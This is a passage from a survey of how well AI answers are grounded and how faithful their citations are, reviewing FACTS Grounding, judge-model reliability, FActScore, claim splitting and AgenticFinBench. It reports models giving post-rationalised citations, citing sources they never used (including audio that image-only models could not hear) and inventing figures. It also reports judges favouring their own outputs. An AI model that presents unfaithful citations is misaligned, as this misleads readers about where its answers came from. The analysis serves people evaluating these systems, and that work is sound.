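Khan and Bhuyan summarise the first column as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI was one in eleven, and the counts for all three sets together give about one in eight. They also report a combined rate of 10.7% for all four sets, but the counts in their results give 8.6%. As with Command R+, these rates count citations that moved after planting, so they don't show that one in seven ordinary citations is unfaithful.

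The rates are far below the 57% for Command R+. The control doesn't explain the difference, because it is zero in this version of the test, but the models and counting rules also differ. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, whether or not the copied words reappeared in the second answer. Their model could cite only one passage per sentence, whereas examples in the earlier paper have several citations on one statement, so Command R+ could perhaps cite the altered document while still citing the original.

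Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have cited the altered passage because it was following the prompt, which told it to answer using only the passages. After the planting, that passage did contain words from the model's answer. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so some of the effect may come from their position.

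### Training on correct answers

The three agents in the table learned through *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. In this training, a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference, which makes the behaviour that produced the answer more likely. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search, but none of the three received a reward for citing the right passage.

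Khan and Bhuyan compared each of the three agents with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three started from. The rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than that model's, by at most 4.3 points on any question set, and none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search had a higher rate than the model on all four sets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers changed where the words went or how they counted citations.

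The researchers conclude that rewarding correct answers "buys nothing in citation faithfulness", but their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so the training may have had a smaller effect. They also switched off the agents' own search and gave every model the same five passages, which made the comparison fairer but took the agents out of the setting they had trained for. That may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the original model. The two models' answers therefore cover partly different questions. No model in the experiment had trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so even a clear difference could have come from the data.

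Still, there is little reason to expect this training to improve citations, because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage gets the full reward. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding a penalty whenever planted words lead a model to cite a passage. This would take little computation, but a model might learn to ignore odd fragments at the end of passages without relying more on the passages it cites.

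### Citations added after writing

Wallat and colleagues call citations unfaithful by design if a system adds them after the model has written its answer, because the search for matching passages is unrelated to how the model produced the answer. They consider citations that the model writes along with its answer more likely to be faithful, but not guaranteed to be.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards. Eight models tried both approaches on 100 questions from WorldSense, which mostly tests recognition of what happens in a video, and 100 from Video-MMMU, which uses educational videos and needs more reasoning. The models cited stretches of the soundtrack or the picture, such as the audio from 0:42 to 0:46. To add citations afterwards, they first answered without any and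 then received a prompt to add them sentence by sentence.

The score is *coverage* multiplied by *attribution*. Coverage is the share of checkable sentences that have a citation, and attribution combines citation precision and recall for the atomic claims in those sentences. Statements of pure reasoning don't need a citation.

| Model | WorldSense: while writing | WorldSense: afterwards | Video-MMMU: while writing | Video-MMMU: afterwards |
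|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1 | 60.8 | 41.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.4 | 69.2 | 56.9 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.7 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 29.0 | 45.4 | 9.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 31.3 | 56.3 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 25.5 | 69.4 | 17.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 30.8 | 48.2 | 7.6 | 18.9 |
| Molmo2 | 39.7 | 33.2 | 19.3 | 11.4 |

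Adding citations after writing the answer raised the scores of seven of the eight models on the recognition questions. On the reasoning questions, it lowered the scores of four models, including all three Gemini models, which had the highest scores when they cited as they wrote.

Much of the improvement came from giving more sentences a citation. For Gemini 3 Pro on WorldSense, coverage rose from 78.3% to 97.0%, while attribution rose only from 64.9 to 67.1. On Video-MMMU, its coverage rose slightly and its attribution fell from 67.3 to 43.7. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's coverage on Video-MMMU nearly tripled, which raised its score even though its attribution fell from 21.8 to 17.9.

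Wan and colleagues use examples to explain the difference between the question sets. When a question is about what a video shows, the second pass gives the model another chance to find the right moment. When the model has solved a problem with knowledge from its training, the video may not show any step of the solution, and the model cites an introductory frame or an unrelated diagram. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the videos.

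A practical advantage of adding citations afterwards is that it can't change the answer, as asking for them during writing sometimes did. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on WorldSense fell from 71.4% to 70.0%, and Qwen3-VL-Thinking's on Video-MMMU rose from 51% to 60%. With 100 questions per set, Gemini's drop could easily be chance.

The experiment also produced citations to sources that the models could not have used, although the models wrote these citations along with their answers. Three of the models process images but not sound, yet they cited the soundtrack. On Video-MMMU, audio made up 31.6% of Qwen3-VL-Thinking's citations. On WorldSense, Molmo2 cited audio 406 times, and the automatic grader put the precision of these citations at 45.1%. The grader found that much of the cited audio supported the claims, perhaps because the models guessed from the picture or from captions what someone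 was saying.

### Whether a reader needs a causal citation

Someone who only wants to verify a claim can reasonably ignore how the model arrived at it. If Molmo2 cites a moment when a speaker says what the answer claims, the reader can listen and confirm it. People also look up references for things they already know, and this isn't thought to make the references worse. A source the model never used may even be better to cite. If a model takes an unemployment figure from a blog that copied it from a ministry, the ministry's page is more useful for checking the figure. On this view, verification requires only that the sources pass the "according to" test, even if the citations are added afterwards.

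Wallat and colleagues argue that it isn't always enough for a cited document to support the answer. In law and medicine, the documents can be so complex that a reader can't easily judge whether they do. The reader then needs to know whether the model used the documents correctly or answered from memory and cited whatever agreed with it. Otherwise, they argue, the citation creates misplaced trust.

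This problem is real, but a causal citation solves only part of it. A model can rely on a document and still misread it, as one probably did when it gave the wrong range of weeks for the best ultrasound pictures. Comparing the answer with the passage would have revealed the mistake, but knowing that the passage caused the answer would not have. A reader who can't make that comparison needs an expert or a simpler source, even with a causal citation.

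Khan and Bhuyan go further and claim that a careful reader's check would not catch post-rationalisation, but their own example doesn't support this. A reader who opened the altered passage would find a summary of a cartoon with "Heath Ledger plays the" added to the end. Nothing in it shows that Ledger played the Joker in "The Dark Knight", so a reader checking for support would reject the citation.

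A more serious worry is that a system that settles on an answer first and then looks for a source that agrees may pass over documents that disagree, and the reader sees only the one it cites. But a citation to a source the model did use to reach its answer can have the same fault if the model read one page and ignored the rest. The system would have to report the contrary evidence as well to protect the reader.

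Whether a source caused an answer matters more when the reader wants to know about the system, not just the claim. Suppose a hospital withdraws a dosing guideline and wants to find every answer that depended on it. If the citations are post-rationalised, searching them for the guideline will return some answers that the model would have given without it, and miss others that came from the guideline but cite another document.

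## FACTS Grounding and the use of judge models

A grader can check whether a document supports an answer without knowing how the model arrived at it. Human grading is slow and expensive, so most large evaluations use judge models. Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 examples that uses judge models for every score. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the judges work and how often they disagree with people.

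### One document, one request

Contractors put together each example in FACTS Grounding, which consists of an instruction, a document from the web and a user's request. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law, and average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. One document is about robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the user asks how the robots work and how they might affect the people who do the job now.

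The wording of the instruction varies, but it always restricts the model to the document, for example with "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." A true fact that the model adds from memory therefore counts as a fault. The designers excluded requests that call for creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a lack of those skills usually doesn't explain a model's failure. They published 860 examples and kept another 859 private so that developers can't train on them.

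### Why the judges first check for an answer

If the benchmark tested only grounding, a model could score well by saying very little. For example, if a user asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the model could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The company's report would support this sentence, but the reply gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

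The judges therefore check whether each response addresses the request. They see the request, the response and another response for comparison, but not the document. They can spot a vague reply, but not an omission that only someone who had read the document would notice. Jacovi and colleagues also tried including the document, but the judges then agreed less with human labels.

The benchmark disqualifies a response only if all three judges find major issues with it, so it removes only the worst responses. On 450 test responses, the individual judges seem to have missed between 63% and 81% of the responses that people considered ineligible. Because all three must agree, the panel could catch at most 19%, the share that its least sensitive judge caught. Jacovi and colleagues required agreement to keep the benchmark focused on grounding. Disqualification lowered the average scores of the nine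 models tested at launch by 0.4 to 2.9 points.

The judges also decide whether each response is grounded, meaning that the prompt, including the document, supports every claim that needs support. Greetings and opinions don't need support.

The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They don't vote on grounding. Instead, the benchmark averages their verdicts. For $N$ responses, let $e_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is eligible, and let $g_{ik}$ be 1 if judge $k$ considers it grounded. The final score is

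$$
\text{score} = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,(g_{i1} + g_{i2} + g_{i3}).
$$

An eligible response that two of the three judges pass therefore earns two-thirds of a point.

### Choosing the judges' prompts

Jacovi and colleagues tested each judge with seven prompts on about 400 human-labelled responses. The published error rates imply that people labelled 344 responses as grounded and 62 as ungrounded.

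Because so few responses were ungrounded, a judge that passed every response would match about 85% of the labels. With one prompt, GPT-4o passed 61 of the 62 ungrounded responses and still matched 83.7% of all labels. Jacovi and colleagues therefore chose prompts by *macro-F1*, which calculates F1 separately for grounded and ungrounded responses and averages the two. The table shows the prompt they chose for each judge.

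| Judge | What the prompt asks for | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses rejected | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | A label for each sentence, with an excerpt as evidence | 35 of 62 (56%) | 18 of 344 (5%) | 71.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A verdict on each sentence, then one on the response | 28 of 62 (45%) | 39 of 344 (11%) | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | A label for each sentence, with an excerpt as evidence | 20 of 62 (32%) | 59 of 344 (17%) | 69.7 |

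Even with these prompts, the judges passed between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded responses. With a simpler prompt that asked only for a verdict on the whole response, they passed 73% to 95%. When a stricter prompt made GPT-4o check its sentence labels a second time, it passed only 18% of the ungrounded responses but rejected 39% of the grounded ones.

### Launch scores and favouritism

The launch scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the judges differed. In the table, each judge's column gives the average of its scores on the public and private examples.

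| Model | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 88% | 77% | 86% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 88% | 79% | 82% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 72% | 81% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 70% | 84% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 73% | 78% | 78.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81% | 64% | 77% | 74.2% |
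| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 62% | 70% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 72% | 50% | 64% | 62.0% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 69% | 51% | 65% | 61.7% |

Jacovi and colleagues found that judges generally rated their own outputs higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average, which was one reason they used a panel. The judges differed far more in overall strictness, with Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores averaging 82% and GPT-4o's 66%. But strictness doesn't change the ranking if it applies equally to every model, whereas a judge that scores its own outputs higher can.

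The table also allows a rough check of whether judges favour other models from their own company. The check predicts each score from the model's average and the judge's overall strictness, then compares the prediction with the actual score. The Claude judge gave the two Claude models about 2 points more than predicted. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave Google's three models about 2 points less, and GPT-4o gave OpenAI's four about 1 point less. This isn't a consistent pattern of favouritism, though some may be hidden because a lenient judge has little room to raise the best models' scores.

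### New judges for the same prompts

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark as part of a suite that also tests models on memory, web search and questions about images. The new version uses the same prompts but replaces the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with a slightly modified judge prompt. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, holds the private examples and tests the models.

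The new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, catch more ungrounded responses than the original three. In a new set of 320 responses, people had labelled 68 as ungrounded. The original three judges, using the original prompt, each passed between 48 and 58 of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 and GPT-5 passed 22. But Gemini also rejected 42 of the 252 grounded responses, and GPT-5 rejected 69.

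| Model | Grounding score, second version |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 29.3% |

These scores aren't comparable with those from the first version. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently from the first version. The models may have changed slightly in the meantime, but stricter judges more likely explain a drop of about 14 points on the same prompts.

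The top four models come from the two companies that supply the judges. Favouritism by the judges could have contributed, but it wasn't enough to put every model from those companies ahead of the others, since GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini all scored below Claude Opus 4.5.

On 25 March 2026, Doroshenko's newsletter The Aggregate Digest ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in the suite's overall average and GPT-5.2 first in grounding, with 76.17%. GPT-5.2's grounding score is only 2 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's from December, a difference about the size of the margin of error. The rankings predate models released in the following months.

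### How far people and a judge model agree

The FACTS designers treat human labels as correct when they test a judge. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to question this. The study comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. It compared GPT-4o with NIST's trained human assessors on the answers that 45 submissions gave to 36 queries.

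The assessors had a smaller task than the FACTS judges. They read one sentence of an answer and the first passage it cited, and decided whether the passage gave full, partial or no support. GPT-4o received the same texts, with instructions based on the "according to" test.

For 22 queries, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels and judged 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. The published totals and percentages are enough to reconstruct how the labels compared:

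| Human label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| Partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| None | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| All | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

The person's and GPT-4o's labels matched for 56% of the pairs. If GPT-4o had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions, about 34% would have matched. In five-sixths of the disagreements, either the person or GPT-4o chose "partial". In the most common disagreement, GPT-4o labeled the support "partial" and the person labeled it "none". Merging "partial" and "none" into "not fully supported" would raise agreement to 74%.

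GPT-4o was also more lenient overall. If full support counts as 1 and partial support as a half, its labels average 64% over all the pairs, compared with 53% for the human labels. Yet GPT-4o and the human assessors ranked the submissions similarly. Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement, was above 0.79, which means they put roughly nine in ten pairs of submissions in the same order.

### Seeing the model's verdict first

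For the other 14 queries, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own, and agreement was 72% on these 4,165 pairs. Some of the increase could be because these queries had easier material.

Thakur and colleagues suggest that the assessors accepted GPT-4o's label unless it was obviously wrong. This fits the results, in which matching "partial" labels rose from 11.9% to 18.7% of pairs, while cases where GPT-4o chose "full" and the person chose "none" stayed about as common (5.9% and 6.3%). But seeing a label could also help assessors by prompting them to reread the passage. The researchers could have separated the two effects only by giving the same pairs to assessors with and without GPT-4o's labels. In either case, an assessor who has seen the label no longer provides an independent check on the judge.

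Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess 537 pairs from scratch to find out whether GPT-4o or the original assessor was right when their labels differed. Among the pairs from the first 22 queries, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% and with the original assessor on 31%. The researchers conclude that judge models can be a reliable alternative to people.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The third opinion came from one person, who disagreed with GPT-4o on about half of the disputed pairs. This person was also more lenient than both GPT-4o and the NIST assessors, labelling half of the pairs "full", while the NIST assessors had labelled 47% "none". The recheck may mainly show that the NIST assessors were strict. A second judge model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more often than the third person did, but this may only mean that the two models share biases.

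Some of the human errors were clear, however. One assessor chose "none" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Another assessor chose "full" for a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles that the passage didn't support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as overlooking the end of a sentence or giving "partial" to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme.

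### What a judge's errors do to a score

In a hypothetical example, a system writes 1,000 answers, 200 of them unsupported. A judge model accepts 20% of the unsupported answers and rejects 5% of the supported ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Unsupported | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the judge never rejected a supported answer, it would reject only 160 answers, and the measured rate of unsupported answers would be 16% instead of 20%. The 40 wrong rejections offset the 40 unsupported answers that the judge passes, so the measured rate is exactly right even though 80 verdicts are wrong. An accurate overall rate therefore doesn't prove that the judge is accurate. On its test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 77% of the responses, close to the 79% that people passed, but it passed more than half of the ungrounded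 ones.

If a share $u$ of the answers is unsupported, and the judge misses a share $\beta$ of those and rejects a share $\alpha$ of the supported ones, the measured rate $m$ is

$$
m = (1-\beta)\,u + \alpha\,(1-u).
$$

The next table applies this to three systems, with $\beta = 20\%$.

| True rate of unsupported answers | Measured rate, no wrong rejections | Measured rate, 5% wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
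| 10% | 8% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 40% | 32% | 35% |

The judge makes the systems look more alike than they are but keeps them in the right order, because its error rates are the same for all three. If the error rates differ between systems, the order can change. Suppose the judge makes no wrong rejections but misses a fifth of one system's unsupported answers and half of another's. If the true rates of unsupported answers are 20% and 30%, the measured rates are 16% and 15%, so the worse system is ranked higher. Favouritism could cause this, as could a writing style that makes unsupported claims harder to notice.

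The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for FACTS Grounding scores. On their test set, the two new judges passed an average of 78% of the responses that humans had labelled grounded. A model that never made an unsupported claim would therefore score only about 78% if the judges passed its answers at the same rate. GPT-5.2's 76.17% may be close to that limit, though some of the human labels could be wrong where the judges disagreed with them.

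However, the judges' error rates can't be the same for every model. The judges passed an average of 42% of the ungrounded responses in the test. If that rate held for every model, even one with no grounded answers would score about 42%, but OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. Disqualified responses may explain part of this, but the judges probably also caught a larger share of these models' unsupported answers. A long answer with several unsupported claims gives a judge more chances to find one.

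### One verdict for a whole answer

A single verdict per answer can still separate systems that are far apart. When Jacovi and colleagues combined the six rankings from their three judges and two sets of examples, the combined ranking matched the order of the average scores. Small gaps are less certain. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led Gemini 1.5 Flash by 0.7 points at launch, but each score had a margin of error of 1.8 points.

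The verdict doesn't record how many claims failed, or which ones. A careful ten-sentence answer with one wrong date fails, and so does an entirely invented answer. All three original judges labelled every sentence of a response, but the score doesn't include those labels. An evaluator who wants this detail can split the answer into atomic claims or write separate criteria for each question.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding but 13 points higher on the suite's test of factual memory. It may add more information from memory to its answers, or it may misread documents more often. Both faults lower the grounding score in the same way, so a developer would have to read the rejected sentences to tell them apart.

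## Checking an answer claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out a procedure for checking atomic claims that much later work follows. They applied it to biographies, which consist mostly of specific statements that an encyclopedia can settle. Models received the prompt "Tell me a bio of" with one of 183 names, and each biography went through four steps:

1. *Splitting.* InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, broke the biography into atomic claims, and people corrected the list.
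2. *Gathering evidence.* Annotators searched the English Wikipedia for each claim.
3. *Judging.* They labelled the claim supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.
4. *Aggregating.* The biography's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported.

For a biography $y$ with atomic claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$
f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,].
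$$

A model's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, leaving out refusals.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These models are long out of date, but their scores show how much the counting rules matter. The published shares imply that irrelevant claims were counted in the denominator, so they lowered a score as much as unsupported claims did. PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant text from its search results, and excluding irrelevant claims would have raised its score to roughly 85%.

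Min and colleagues also automated the check by retrieving Wikipedia passages for each claim and having a judge model label the claim. They report scores within 2 percentage points of the human scores, but only when they chose the best version of the judge for each model they graded. No single version was that accurate for all three models.

The score counts every claim equally and ignores omissions, so it favors short, cautious biographies. It also measures support from Wikipedia, not from the sources a system cites. PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so whether a sentence had a citation was almost unrelated to whether Wikipedia supported it.

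### What splitting can lose

A claim can change meaning when it loses the words around it. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, a tool that splits text into triples of subject, relation and object, puts the population, the date and the restriction into separate triples, so the first claim becomes that France has a population of 64.5 million. A judge that finds a figure including the overseas departments may reject this claim, even though the original sentence was right.

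*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives an example of an extracted claim that is broader than its source sentence. A sentence reports that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A judge might call the claim false after finding that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare.

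They suggest testing whether such a loss matters by writing a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, gathering evidence for each version separately, and comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the missing context mattered. Missing context can still cause an error when the verdicts match. For example, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence that calls him the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search might find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the evaluator would then accept the claim based on evidence about the wrong man.

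One remedy is to split answers into fewer claims. VeriScore, another tool, keeps the date and the restriction in a single claim about France's population, but a wrong year then fails the whole claim. TriQua, by Liu and colleagues, keeps a core statement together with its qualifiers but scores each part separately. Suppose an answer consists of the population sentence and "France is located in Europe", and only the year is wrong. VeriScore would count one of two claims as supported, while TriQua would count three of four parts.

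Partial credit shows which part of an answer is wrong, but it can score a false claim too highly. If a drug is safe for most people but not during pregnancy, the claim that it is safe during pregnancy could count as half right.

On 157 biographies, scores from all three tools correlated about equally well with human scores (0.88 to 0.89 for the main judge model). However, the human scores were based on the atomic facts in the 2023 study, so this test can't show whether keeping the qualifiers makes a score more accurate.

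Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim per state, and point out that one could also extract "California exists". If only one of the two states had a ban, the answer would score 1/2. Adding "California exists" and "New York exists" would raise the score to 3/4 without any change to the answer. Scores are therefore comparable only if the answers were split by the same method.

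### A result that came from truncated evidence

The judge must also see the evidence in full. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two systems that answered 13 questions from 24 research papers. The RAG system searched the papers once per question and gave the model the five best passages. For the wiki system, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the papers in advance as linked pages, which an agent browsed for up to 30 turns per question. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote the answers in both systems.

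Cochran publicly registered the hypotheses and decision rules for the comparison before any judge scored an answer. He added the claim-level check later, so it was not preregistered. Claude Opus 4.7 split the answers into 466 claims and noted which sources each one cited. GPT-5.4 then compared each cited claim with the cited text and labelled it supported, partial, contradicted or unsupported. A claim that went beyond the text in any way could be labelled partial at best.

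In the first results, 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims were supported, against 18.9% for RAG, but the gap came from an error in the scoring script. The script gave GPT-5.4 only the first 1,500 characters of each passage. The RAG passages were about 2,500 characters long and the wiki excerpts about 430, so the script cut the evidence for 128 of the 132 cited RAG claims and for none of the wiki's 241. Cochran had suggested a reasonable but mistaken explanation for the gap, that compiling a wiki puts evidence into a form that already resembles the claims an answer will make.

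Cochran then had GPT-5.4 judge the same claims again with the full passages. The table includes some first-run shares calculated from his counts.

| Verdict on cited claims | RAG, cut passages | RAG, full passages | Wiki, first run | Wiki, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 18.9% | 53.8% | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Partial | 44.7% | 31.1% | 53.1% | 51.0% |
| Contradicted | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
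| Unsupported | 34.1% | 12.1% | 6.2% | 7.1% |

A judge model can give different labels when the same run is repeated. To measure this, Cochran also repeated the RAG run with the passages still cut. GPT-5.4 changed 19 of the 132 labels, and the supported share rose only to 22.7%. With full passages it changed 57 labels, so the cut explains most of the difference.

Cochran discovered the error when two people labelled a sample of 100 claims using the full passages. Both annotators found support for 14 RAG claims that GPT-5.4 had labelled as having none. In 13 of these cases, some of the claim's key terms appeared only after the first 1,500 characters. Repeating the original run would not have exposed the error, because the judge gave fairly consistent labels on the same incomplete evidence.

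The corrected table doesn't establish that RAG is better, because the order depends on whether partially supported claims count as supported. If they do, the wiki leads by 93% to 85%. The two annotators were more lenient than GPT-5.4. Both rated 78% of the sampled RAG claims as supported, and they rated 78% and 86% of the wiki's claims as supported. Both found RAG claims unsupported more often (16%, against 6% or 10% for the wiki), but with 50 claims per system this difference could be chance. Even with full passages, GPT-5.4 agreed with the two annotators on only 69 and 65 of the 100 claims.

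GPT-5.4 also made mistakes about a claim's conditions. One answer gave a hazard ratio (a measure of relative risk) of 1.38. In the first run, GPT-5.4 labelled this contradicted because the cited table gives 1.37. The table gives both figures, each for a different definition of a major cardiovascular event, and the answer had reported both correctly.

GPT-5.4 checked RAG claims against text from the papers, but it checked wiki claims against excerpts from wiki pages, which are Claude's summaries of the papers. One wiki answer gave a p-value of 0.057 where the cited text has 0.066, and GPT-5.4 caught the mismatch. If Claude had miscopied the number as 0.057 when it compiled the page, the claim would have passed. Cochran did not measure how accurately the pages reflect the papers, so the wiki's rate doesn't show how many of its claims the original research supports.

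### Which claims to count

The rates above cover only claims with a citation. The RAG answers also contained 18 uncited claims, and the wiki answers contained 75. Cochran also reports rates in which he counts all of these as unsupported. The counts in the table follow from his percentages.

| | RAG | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, among cited claims | 71 of 132 (53.8%) | 100 of 241 (41.5%) |
| Supported, among all claims | 71 of 150 (47.3%) | 100 of 316 (31.6%) |
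| Unsupported, among cited claims | 16 of 132 (12.1%) | 17 of 241 (7.1%) |
| Unsupported, among all claims | 34 of 150 (22.7%) | 92 of 316 (29.1%) |

The wiki has the lower rate of unsupported claims when only cited claims are counted, but the higher rate when uncited claims are included.

In the Harlow footbridge example, too, two of the three cited sentences had support, but only two of the four sentences overall. Readers can use the supported share of cited claims to judge how far to trust a citation, and the supported share of all claims to judge how much of the answer they can verify from its citations. A developer could raise the first figure by having the model cite only its safest claims.

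The share of all claims also has a weakness, because it mixes missing citations with missing support. An uncited claim may well follow from a passage that the model received, but GPT-5.4 never checked whether it did.

Percentages also don't show how much information an answer contains. The wiki's answers averaged 740 words and RAG's 385. In total, the wiki's answers made 100 supported claims and 216 that were not fully supported or had no citation, while RAG's made 71 and 79, respectively. Someone looking for leads might prefer the wiki's answers, but RAG's would be much less work to verify sentence by sentence.

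### Grounded in the record, confirmed elsewhere

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) checks separately whether a claim rests on something the agent read and whether it is true. An uncited claim may still rest on something the agent read, and a claim may be true even if nothing the agent read supports it. The benchmark, from NashNova Research, has 230 financial questions based on real user requests, with no reference answers. The paper tests 18 *configurations*, each a model combined with a *harness*, the program that runs the model and gives it tools.

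DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first splits each response into atomic claims. Its prompt tries to prevent the losses described above, since a numerical claim has to name its subject, measure and value and keep any stated unit, currency and period. An auditing agent then examines each claim in two stages:

- *Provenance.* The auditor looks in the agent's trajectory for support for every substantive part of the claim. Tool results, retrieved text and calculations from recorded numbers count as evidence, but the agent's own reasoning does not. The claim is either grounded or ungrounded.
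- *Verification.* The auditor checks whether the claim is true, using reliable material from the trajectory and searching for more if needed. It refutes a claim only if evidence explicitly conflicts with it. If the evidence is insufficient, the claim remains unverified.

The two stages give four outcomes, shown here with one of the benchmark's examples for each.

| Outcome | Does the trajectory support it? | Is it true? | Example |
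|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | yes | confirmed, refuted or unclear | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970 |
| Verified but ungrounded | no | confirmed | The cost of capital includes lenders' interest and the return investors demand |
| Unverified | no | unclear | Core property assets yield 5–5.5% when interest rates are high |
| Hallucinated | no | refuted | Shares in the toy company Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year |

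The inflation claim is grounded but wrong. The agent took it from notes on *The Intelligent Investor*, but the book itself gives a historical average of about 2.5%. The Pop Mart claim is labeled hallucinated even though the agent had retrieved relevant data, which implied a fall of about 17%. The label therefore covers both misused evidence and invention without distinguishing them.

The next table gives results for ten of the 18 configurations. The first four columns of figures show shares of claims, and the last shows the share of responses with at least one hallucinated claim.

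| Model and harness | Grounded | Verified but ungrounded | Unverified | Hallucinated | Responses affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 83.8% | 14.8% | 1.4% | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 80.3% | 17.2% | 2.4% | 0.09% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DSH | 58.3% | 35.0% | 6.4% | 0.31% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Pi | 85.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.20% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini CLI | 80.0% | 13.4% | 6.4% | 0.23% | 12.6% |
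| Claude Opus 5.5, DSH | 43.7% | 46.9% | 8.6% | 0.80% | 21.7% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi hosted | 82.1% | 13.7% | 3.8% | 0.45% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 96.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.62% | 41.7% |
| DuMate, DuMate CLI | 12.2% | 62.0% | 23.4% | 2.38% | 41.7% |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 1.0% | 70.9% | 26.0% | 2.13% | 47.0% |

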